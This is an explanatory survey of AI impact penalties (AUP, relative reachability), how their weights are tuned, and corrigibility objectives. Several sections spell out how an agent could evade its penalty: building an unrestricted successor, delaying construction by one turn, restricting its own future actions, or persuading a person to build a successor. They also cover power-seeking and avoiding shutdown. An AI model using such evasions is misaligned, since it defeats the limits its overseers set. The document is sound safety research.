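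The revised penalty also doesn't apply to harm that brings the agent no power. Turner thought that very capable agents might do most of their damage by seeking power, so a penalty had to deal with that before it could also deal with smaller side effects. Krakovna wasn't convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can all happen without anyone taking over the world, and a very capable AI could cause one.

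As an example, Krakovna imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape by accident. The resulting pandemic might kill almost everyone without improving the AI's ability to design viruses. The penalty would therefore not discourage the AI from causing the pandemic, though it would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at designing viruses.

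Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make as many paperclips as possible this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still thought there was a useful distinction to find.

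Turner had never been confident that the formula was final. At the end of the same series of posts, Turner estimated a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Turner later agreed that it was strange for the revised formula to penalise an agent for moving towards its objective, and came to think that penalising gains across a range of goals gave more sensible incentives than penalising gains in the agent's own goal.

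### A successor outside the penalty

AUP measures what one particular agent could do. In *Appendix*, a post about how a "subagent" could become powerful, Armstrong (2020) argued that an agent could get around this measure by building a successor to do the work.

In Armstrong's example, a robot has to reach a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that would permanently let the robot teleport. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting, so the attainable auxiliary reward depends on how close the robot is to a device. If the penalty weight is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest device. It reaches the blue button without becoming more powerful, as the designers intended.

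Now suppose the robot can build another robot from materials nearby. It stays two moves from a device while it works, and its own quickest route to the red button doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. Once the successor is active, the first robot does nothing while the successor walks to an alcove, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button. Any robot on the button earns the reward, so this is the best plan if walking there would take at least three turns longer than building the successor.

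Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, whatever the successor does. Only the penalties from building the successor matter, and the agent can avoid those by programming the successor suitably. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example in which the successor waits two turns and then acts without restriction. During those two turns, the first agent could still have reached the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability doesn't change.

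In general, the successor has to help or hinder the first agent only when that agent is pursuing an auxiliary reward, and then just enough to keep the first agent's auxiliary values constant. Since the first agent never pursues one, the successor never has to do this. Inaction rollouts close part of this loophole. They simulate the first agent doing nothing, which is what it really does, so the successor can't behave well only in the simulation. The comparison then works much like an inaction baseline from the moment the successor exists.

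The inaction baseline resists the trick in some cases, as Armstrong found by working through different kinds of penalty.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | successor avoids it | successor mostly avoids it |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | successor avoids it | penalty still works |
| Changes in a long list of facts about the world | successor avoids it | penalty still works |

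Under the inaction baseline, a penalty on gains stops the first agent from *being able* to press the red button too easily. It doesn't stop a successor from standing next to the button, as long as the first agent can't order the successor to press it. The penalty still discourages the successor from actually pressing the button, so it goes from limiting power to limiting what happens, which is a weaker constraint.

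Losses of ability are harder to avoid. If the first agent has to give up its own legs to make the successor mobile, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. It would have to keep control of the successor to make up for the loss. AUP counts both gains and losses, so the successor has to keep the first agent's abilities at about the right level. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card, so that a person can get more money at any time.

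Armstrong concluded that the successor problem undermines AUP more than RR, which counts only losses. Naiff and Goel agree that a successor doesn't break RR directly, but note that it still allows the agent to gain power. A powerful enough agent could change the world drastically while keeping all its options open, and RR would measure little impact. They add that an agent might not need to build anything if it could persuade a person to do the work.

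An agent can also avoid the penalty without a successor, by restricting itself. Suppose a short route passes close to the red button, and the agent would be penalized there because it could easily turn aside and press it. If the agent first makes itself unable to turn while walking, its measured ability to press the button doesn't rise, so it can take the short route without the penalty. Armstrong came to see this as the general problem, because any agent that can limit its own future actions can evade a penalty based on what it could do in future.

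### Turner's reply and what remained

Turner welcomed the teleporter example and wrote under *Appendix* that the gap between measured and actual power was probably "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". The revised penalty was partly meant to close that gap. Turner reasoned that if a successor kept the first agent's ability to earn the *task* reward constant, it would have to give up the power that made the agent want it.

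Armstrong answered with a construction based on an idea from Ofer, a forum commenter. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a successor, and building it is close to the best way to earn the task reward. The agent begins with the successor's program. If the agent finishes the successor in N turns, the successor will restrain the agent for one turn and then start maximising the task reward. If the agent takes N + 1 turns, the successor will start maximising the task reward at once.

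| Agent's choice during construction | Successor finished | Successor starts maximising task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep building | after turn N | after turn N + 1 |
| Do nothing for one turn | after turn N + 1 | after turn N + 1 |

Continuing to build the successor leads to the same expected task reward as pausing, so building never makes the agent more able to earn reward than pausing would, and the numerator of the revised penalty stays at zero. The denominator can still be positive if some other action is slightly better than both, which is why the argument needs building to be close to optimal rather than exactly optimal. Once the successor is running, the first agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

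The trick takes the agent one turn. With a discount factor of 0.996, that delay reduces the value of everything the successor later earns by 0.4%. An agent that stands to gain a great deal from an unrestricted successor would easily accept that loss.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the penalty fails if an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, and wondered whether a different design would remove the incentive to do this. Turner still expected the problem to be fixable, because critics had often claimed to find a fatal flaw in AUP that turned out to be a design choice that could be changed, but conceded that this problem had remained after every improvement so far.

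By September 2021 Turner was less hopeful, and in an interview with AXRP (2021) leaned against there being a clean way to stop a very capable agent from seeking power by adjusting what it maximises. Turner still saw some chance of finding a measure that would penalise an agent for large increases in its ability to pursue its main goal, but not for making widgets. AUP helped in small tests where an agent had to let people switch it off, but Turner wouldn't describe a sufficiently capable AUP agent as reliably open to correction.

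Turner also recalled an earlier idea for using people's judgment in the penalty. In the simulated future, the agent would press a button that asked its engineers to inspect its plan, then do nothing for a month or two. If they disliked the plan enough to switch the agent off, its attainable rewards would fall and the penalty would be large. Turner had stopped working on such schemes after becoming more pessimistic about using AUP for very capable agents.

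Turner told AXRP that competition would be a problem even with a perfect impact measure. If every company had a knob that set how much impact its AI could have, each would be under pressure to set it slightly higher than its rivals. Many companies would be deciding independently, and just one setting its knob too high would be enough to cause a problem.

### Experiments that vary capability

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that makes an agent more capable while keeping its impact penalty fixed. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still left it to future research to find out whether impact measures break when an agent is capable enough. In the comments on Armstrong's longer post, Turner argued that there was already evidence of simple measures scaling well to complex environments. But moving AUP from small gridworlds to SafeLife made the world larger and the auxiliary values harder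 to learn, and didn't test whether a better planner would find a way around the penalty.

In Huang and colleagues' Best-of-N experiments, accuracy eventually fell as the method used the same imperfect reward model to choose from more responses. This comes closer to the right comparison, but the method had no impact penalty, and choosing from more responses is only one way of becoming more capable.

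In 2020, Krakovna suggested a test that would suit the revised penalty. An agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, the penalty would have to produce the first behaviour at some weight, rather than making the agent switch directly between the other two as the weight changes. Repeating the test at a fixed weight with increasingly good planners would also show whether an agent that had behaved well began to take over once it could.

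## How should the penalty weight be set, and can it be corrected in use?

A penalty weight that works for one agent and one task can stop working when either changes, so designers need a way to find a good weight and, preferably, to correct it later. They could start with a very high weight and lower it before deploying the agent. They could let training adjust the weight, or adjust it during use whenever the agent does harm. They could also cap the task reward and set the weight high enough that no task reward outweighs the penalty.

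### Starting high and lowering the weight

The agent does nothing if the penalty weight is high enough, so designers can start with a weight that high and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that one reduction might skip the safe weights. Lindner and colleagues add that with reductions of a fixed size, tuning may always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

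In the three-plan example, the agent chooses the modest plan at weights between 1 and 8. Suppose the designers start at 100 and subtract 10 each time. At 10 the agent does nothing, and at 0 it carries out the harmful plan. Subtracting 5 each time would have worked, but the designers don't know in advance how wide the range is.

Dividing the weight is safer than subtracting from it. Halving from 100 gives 50, 25, 12.5 and then 6.25, at which the agent carries out the modest plan. Halving can't skip a range whose top is at least twice its bottom, wherever the range lies. TurnTrout calls such a range 1-buffered. A range is 2-buffered if its top is at least three times its bottom, and so on.

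TurnTrout proved that designers can guarantee a buffer without listing every plan, provided utility lies between 0 and 1. In the post's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan has at least 0.3 more utility than the worst one. If impact is scaled so that the largest impact of any reasonable plan is 1, a catastrophe loses at least 10λ to the penalty. It has at most 1 more utility than a plan with no impact, so it can't score higher than that plan once λ reaches 0.1. The best reasonable plan loses at most λ and has at least 0.3 more utility than any plan too poor to count as reasonable, so it scores at least as well as all of those plans while λ is no more than 0.3.

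Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent does something useful and avoids every catastrophe. The top of this range is three times the bottom, which makes it 2-buffered. In general, the guarantee is

(least impact of a catastrophe / greatest impact of a reasonable plan) × (utility gap between reasonable plans) ≥ 1 + buffer

A refined version also uses the utility of the worst reasonable plan. If that utility is 0.4, a catastrophe can improve on it by at most 0.6, and its impact is at least 9 higher, so the bottom of the range falls to 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The top is then 4.5 times the bottom. TurnTrout calls this 4.5-buffering, but by the post's definition it is 3.5-buffering.

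Designers who knew these numbers could set the weight at 0.3 without tuning. The numbers are hard to know, because the ratio of 10 has to hold for the measured impact of every catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. If one catastrophe's measured impact were only three times that of a reasonable plan, the refined formula would put the bottom of the range at 0.6/2 = 0.3, the same as the top, leaving no buffer. TurnTrout accepts that designers would still estimate the ratio informally, but argues that they would at least be reasoning about the right quantity.

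A team can also know that its range is buffered without knowing where the range is. The post describes a team that has proved its range 1-buffered and plans to start at R = 1, where R is 1/λ, but that could already be unsafe. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and adding the same amount each time. The first step halves λ, the second reduces it by a third and the third by a quarter, so the steps become proportionally smaller as λ falls. Subtracting equal amounts from λ would make the steps proportionally larger as λ falls, and so largest where a catastrophe is closest.

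Lowering λ in fine steps takes time. If a paperclip has an impact of 0.001, the designers start at λ = 1,000 and need 124 steps to bring it down to 8. Halving λ at each step would bring it below 8 in seven steps. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner lists the extra training time among the drawbacks of the whole approach, and notes that competition encourages people to cut corners on safety measures that add overhead.

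Stopping at the first weight where the agent works leaves a larger safety margin. At λ = 6.25, the harmful plan's task value could rise from 20 to 83 before the agent preferred it to the modest plan, compared with only 22.4 at λ = 1.2. But this kind of tuning ends when the agent goes into use, and the procedure doesn't correct the weight if the harmful plan's value later rises above the limit.

### Letting training adjust the weight

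Lindner and colleagues mention another way to think about the weight, as the *Lagrange multiplier* of a limit on impact. The designers choose a limit d, and the training process looks for the weight that keeps the agent within it. If J is the policy's expected task reward and J_C its expected cost, the problem is

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J − λ · (J_C − d)

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ held fixed, and then changes the weight by

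λ ← max( 0, λ + ν · (J_C − d) )

where ν is a step size. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price for breaking the limit.

The three-plan example shows a weakness. Suppose the limit on impact is 5, ν is 0.1, and the agent always finds the best plan for the current weight. Starting from zero, the weight reaches 0.8 after one update and then repeats this cycle:

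| Weight λ | Agent's plan | Measured impact | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | harmful | 13 | +0.8 |
| 1.6 | modest | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | modest | 1 | −0.4 |

The average impact over the cycle is (13 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5, which equals the limit, and the agent chooses the harmful plan a third of the time. An agent that could choose plans at random under a limit on expected impact would choose them in the same proportions. If training is in a simulator, the harmful plans chosen during training do no damage, but the plan the finished agent chooses depends on where in the cycle training stops.

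A tighter limit makes the harmful plan less common. With a limit of 1.1, the agent would choose it about once in 120 updates. With a limit of 1 or less, the agent would soon stop choosing it, but to set that limit the designers would have to know how much impact the useful plan needs. Updating the weight also doesn't help when no fixed weight would make the agent choose the modest plan, as happens when that plan's impact is 6. The weight would then move back and forth between values where the agent does nothing and values where it does harm.

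Real training changes a policy more gradually than this, but it has a similar problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced the oscillation to the update rule. The rule adds up past violations, so the weight starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below the limit, and by then the weight may be much too high. They added one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. They also made the tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost, which would help with the rescaling problem of a fixed weight.

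Multiplier methods now dominate safe reinforcement learning for agents that learn without a model of their environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), but oscillation is still a common complaint. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. It reports less oscillation and better results than earlier methods, though only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a neural network choose a separate multiplier for each state, so that caution in one place can't make up for harm in another. This tends to make the oscillation worse, partly because the network may wrongly extend a high penalty from a hazard to the safe area around it, and much of the paper is about making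 such a network stable.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compared fixed and adjusted weights more closely in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They studied simulated walking robots whose sensor readings an attacker can alter slightly. The usual defence is a fixed-weight penalty on how much the robot's behaviour changes under attack. They kept that penalty but raised its weight whenever the estimated loss of reward under attack exceeded a chosen tolerance. They tested each agent against 2,328 attackers of three kinds. The table gives each agent's reward against the kind of attack that hurt it most.

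| Simulated robot | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3,866 |

The improvement for Walker2d is very large, but the weight may not account for all of it, because Andam and colleagues also rescaled the penalty's effect on each update to match the reward's. The fixed-weight version didn't do this. The designers still had to choose the tolerance, and the results depended on it. When they allowed a 50% loss of reward instead of 10%, Walker2d's reward under one kind of attack fell from 4,858 to 1,679. But a stricter tolerance wasn't always better. With a different penalty, HalfCheetah scored 888 at a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 at 20%. A tolerance is easier to understand than a weight because it is a share of the reward, but designers can still get it wrong.

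The way the maximum penalty weight is chosen can also decide how much protection the method gives. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the weight change during deployment but caps it. To set the cap, the researchers tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and took the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. This keeps the agent useful, but in the three-plan example it would remove all the protection. The modest plan earns only 40% of what the harmful plan earns, which is below the 75% threshold, so the cap would be 0.3 and the agent would choose the harmful plan at every allowed weight.

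In these experiments, the designers have a signal for the cost they want to limit. An impact penalty would use measured impact as the cost, and adjusting the weight can't correct errors in that measurement. In the earlier case where the harmful plan's impact was measured as 2, every plan would appear within a limit of 5. The weight would fall to zero, and the agent would carry out the harmful plan every time.

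### Adjusting the weight after observed harm

Overman and Bayati change the weight according to the harm that follows each action, so a faulty impact measure doesn't go uncorrected in the same way. The designers choose a target α for the average loss. After each action they observe a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and update the weight by

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, α = 0.1 and a current weight of 0.5, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.59. A harmless action lowers it to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49. Nine harmless actions cancel the effect of one harmful action, so the weight stays level when one action in ten is harmful, which is the target.

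The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After t + 1 actions, the average loss is exactly

α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / ( η · (t + 1) )

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The weight can't rise far. Once it reaches λ̄, the level at which the agent always does nothing, there are no more losses and the weight comes down again. It therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η, as long as it starts no higher than that, and the average loss is at most

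α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / (t + 1)

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, as long as doing nothing is harmless and every other action has some measured impact.

The second term can be large at first. In the three-plan example, where λ̄ is 8, setting λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.1 gives a bound of 91% after 100 actions, 18.1% after 1,000 and 10.8% after 10,000. Overman and Bayati prove that no analysis could make this term much smaller in the worst case, using an agent with one harmful option that gains G in task value and has a measured impact of 1. If G is 8, the agent does harm 89 times in a row before the weight is high enough to stop it. Starting at λ₀ = 8 instead reduces the bound after 100 actions in the three-plan example to 11%.

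The feedback can contain random errors, because their effect shrinks as the agent takes more actions. But if an inspector consistently overlooks some of the harm, the true average loss can stay above the target permanently. If losses are observed D steps late, the bound rises by D/(t + 1). A delay of 1,000 steps adds 10 percentage points after 10,000 actions, so slow damage like pollution would be difficult to control this way.

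When the target is above zero, the rule lowers the weight after every harmless action, so the weight can eventually become too low to prevent harm. Suppose the agent in the three-plan example faces the same choice repeatedly and starts at λ = 8. It soon begins carrying out the modest plan, and the weight falls by 0.01 each time. After about 700 harmless actions, the weight drops below 1 and the agent carries out the harmful plan. This raises the weight by 0.09, nine harmless actions bring it back below 1, and the cycle repeats. In the long run, one action in ten is harmful, although any fixed weight between 1 and 8 would have prevented every harmful action.

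A target of zero avoids this because the weight then never falls, but this also means that too large an increase can't be reversed. With η = 10, a single harmful action would take the weight from 0 to 10, and the agent would do nothing from then on. Designers could instead set a minimum weight. The bound on the average loss would still hold, because a minimum can only raise the weight. In the example, a minimum of 1.54 would prevent the harmful plan, but designers would need some other way to find that number.

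### Tests of adjustment during use

Overman and Bayati tested their method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each available action for its usefulness. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each scoring the actions on one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. The penalty weight started at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and each game ran for 100 steps with ten random seeds.

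| Method | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates came close to their targets after only 100 steps. Overman and Bayati think the rates for the strictest target were just over 6% because the games were short. The agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the agent with no penalty in the first game, and about a fifth less in the second. But the feedback was unusually good. Sonnet also labelled the violations, and the same labels determined both the baseline action and the loss, so the experiment couldn't reveal harm that the labels missed.

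A gridworld gives a more direct comparison with AUP. An agent crosses a field where eight species live, and it does harm when it steps on a square that contains any of them. The animals are common in summer and sparse in winter, in a cycle of 50 steps. The two agents compared both use auxiliary values for protecting each species, as AUP would. One has a fixed penalty weight of 0.2, and the other adjusts its weight towards a target of 22.5%.

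The two agents' violation rates were almost equal, at 22.5% with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the adjusted one. The agent with the adjusted weight earned more reward, 70 against 62, and its violation rate varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points against 1.3. Over one 70-step stretch of summer, it harmed 61 animals and the fixed-weight agent harmed 88. In winter, it harmed 55 and the fixed-weight agent, which stood still for up to 33 steps in a row, harmed 19.

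Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a good trade because the agent explored nearly twice as many squares. The update rule would also lead us to expect this harm, since when the world becomes safer, the weight falls until the violation rate returns to its target. This may be reasonable for an agent that has to cross the field, but it would be a poor way to handle a harm for which no rate is acceptable.

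The method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because the weight can respond to one only after it happens. For these, Overman and Bayati recommend monitoring each action as well. Long periods without violations also make a catastrophe more likely, because each harmless action lowers the weight. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.1, 7,000 harmless actions would lower it from 8 to 1. Because no loss can exceed 1, a catastrophe raises the weight by no more than the worst ordinary violation. Designers could score ordinary violations much lower, but the weight would then hardly respond to them.

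### Ranking the goals

Nayebi proposed five weighted objectives that put safety ahead of the task from the start, rather than only after harm occurs. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning the agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The table gives a set of weights that meets the conditions when the task reward lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest impact to exclude is 0.5.

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
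|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off | 400 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in how likely the off-switch is to work | 250 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 200 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the measured impact, which is at most 1 | 100 |
| Task | between −10 and 10 | 1 |

A lie lowers the truthfulness score by 2, which reduces the total reward by 400, and could gain at most 100 from lower impact and 20 from the task. Acting without approval loses 800, more than the 770 available from all the other objectives. An impact of 0.5 loses 50, while the task can add at most 20. Nayebi proves that, with these gaps, the best policy in a single round waits for approval, leaves the off-switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact, and only then pursues the task.

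The impact measure is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and the designers supply k auxiliary scores between 0 and 1. The measured impact is the average change in the expected scores:

(1/k) · Σᵢ | expected uᵢ before the action − expected uᵢ after it |

Suppose one score is 1 when a vase is whole and another is 1 when the off-switch works. If an action lowers the probability that the vase is whole from 0.9 to 0.3 and doesn't affect the switch, its measured impact is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3.

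This differs from the original AUP in two ways that could cause trouble. The scores depend on the state itself, whereas AUP's Q-values measure what the agent could still achieve. The penalty also compares the result with the agent's belief before it acts, because doing nothing leaves the world unchanged in Nayebi's model. If the world changes without the agent, those changes would count as the agent's impact, as they do with the starting-state baseline. New information could also count as impact, since a person's reply revealing that the vase was already broken would change the agent's belief but not the vase.

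Zero measured impact is also a very strict standard. To guarantee it, designers have to set the weight high enough to exclude even the smallest impact that any action has. In the three-plan example without the approval step, the smallest impact is the modest plan's, which is 1. Task values differ by up to 20, so the weight would have to be above 20, but the agent already stops working at a weight of 8. A weight of about 1.54 would exclude only the harmful plan, but to choose it, designers would need to know where harmful impacts begin, just as they would with a fixed penalty.

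### When the agent learns the objectives imperfectly

Nayebi also proves a bound for an agent with imperfect versions of the five objectives. The theorem allows for two kinds of error. The *model error* is the largest difference between the learned total and the true one, and the *control error* is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible true total. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or has any measured impact is at most

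(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (control error + 4 × model error)

The three Δs are the safety margins by which the weights exceed Nayebi's conditions for deference, truthfulness and low impact. For the weights in the table, the margins are 280, 280 and 30, so the first factor is about 0.04.

That result is less reassuring once we include model error. Suppose the agent plans perfectly and knows the weights, but its score for each objective can be wrong by 0.01. The weights add up to 951, so the total can be wrong by 9.51. The bound on the probability of failure is then about 0.04 × 4 × 9.51, or roughly 1.5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, each score would have to be accurate to within about 0.000065. Making the four safety weights ten times larger would lower the bound by only about a third, because the errors grow along with the margins.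 The true probability of failure may be far below the bound, but we can't prove that with this theorem.

These error limits also have to hold for every possible history, not just on average. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, but the theorem assumes a maximum error. Nayebi considers learning these scores accurately the main remaining problem. The suggested version of AUP for language models, based on distances between a model's internal representations, would need richer training data before it could cover agents that work with tools for hours.

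Over several rounds the bound weakens quickly. It includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

for T rounds with discount factor γ. The theorem's other conditions can be met only if γ is below 1/9, so each extra round makes this factor more than nine times larger. At γ = 0.1, it is 11,111 after five rounds. If the rest of the bound came to one in a million, the bound for five rounds would be about 1.1%, and for seven rounds it would be above 1.

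The multi-round theorem also covers agents that create other agents, but it assumes that every new agent inherits the same five objectives. Nayebi recommends building this rule into the action that creates them. Armstrong's robot avoided its penalty by writing a suitable program for its successor, which it could not do if the rule held. The ranking of the objectives does not enforce the rule, so designers would have to block every other way of making a successor, including persuading a person to build one.
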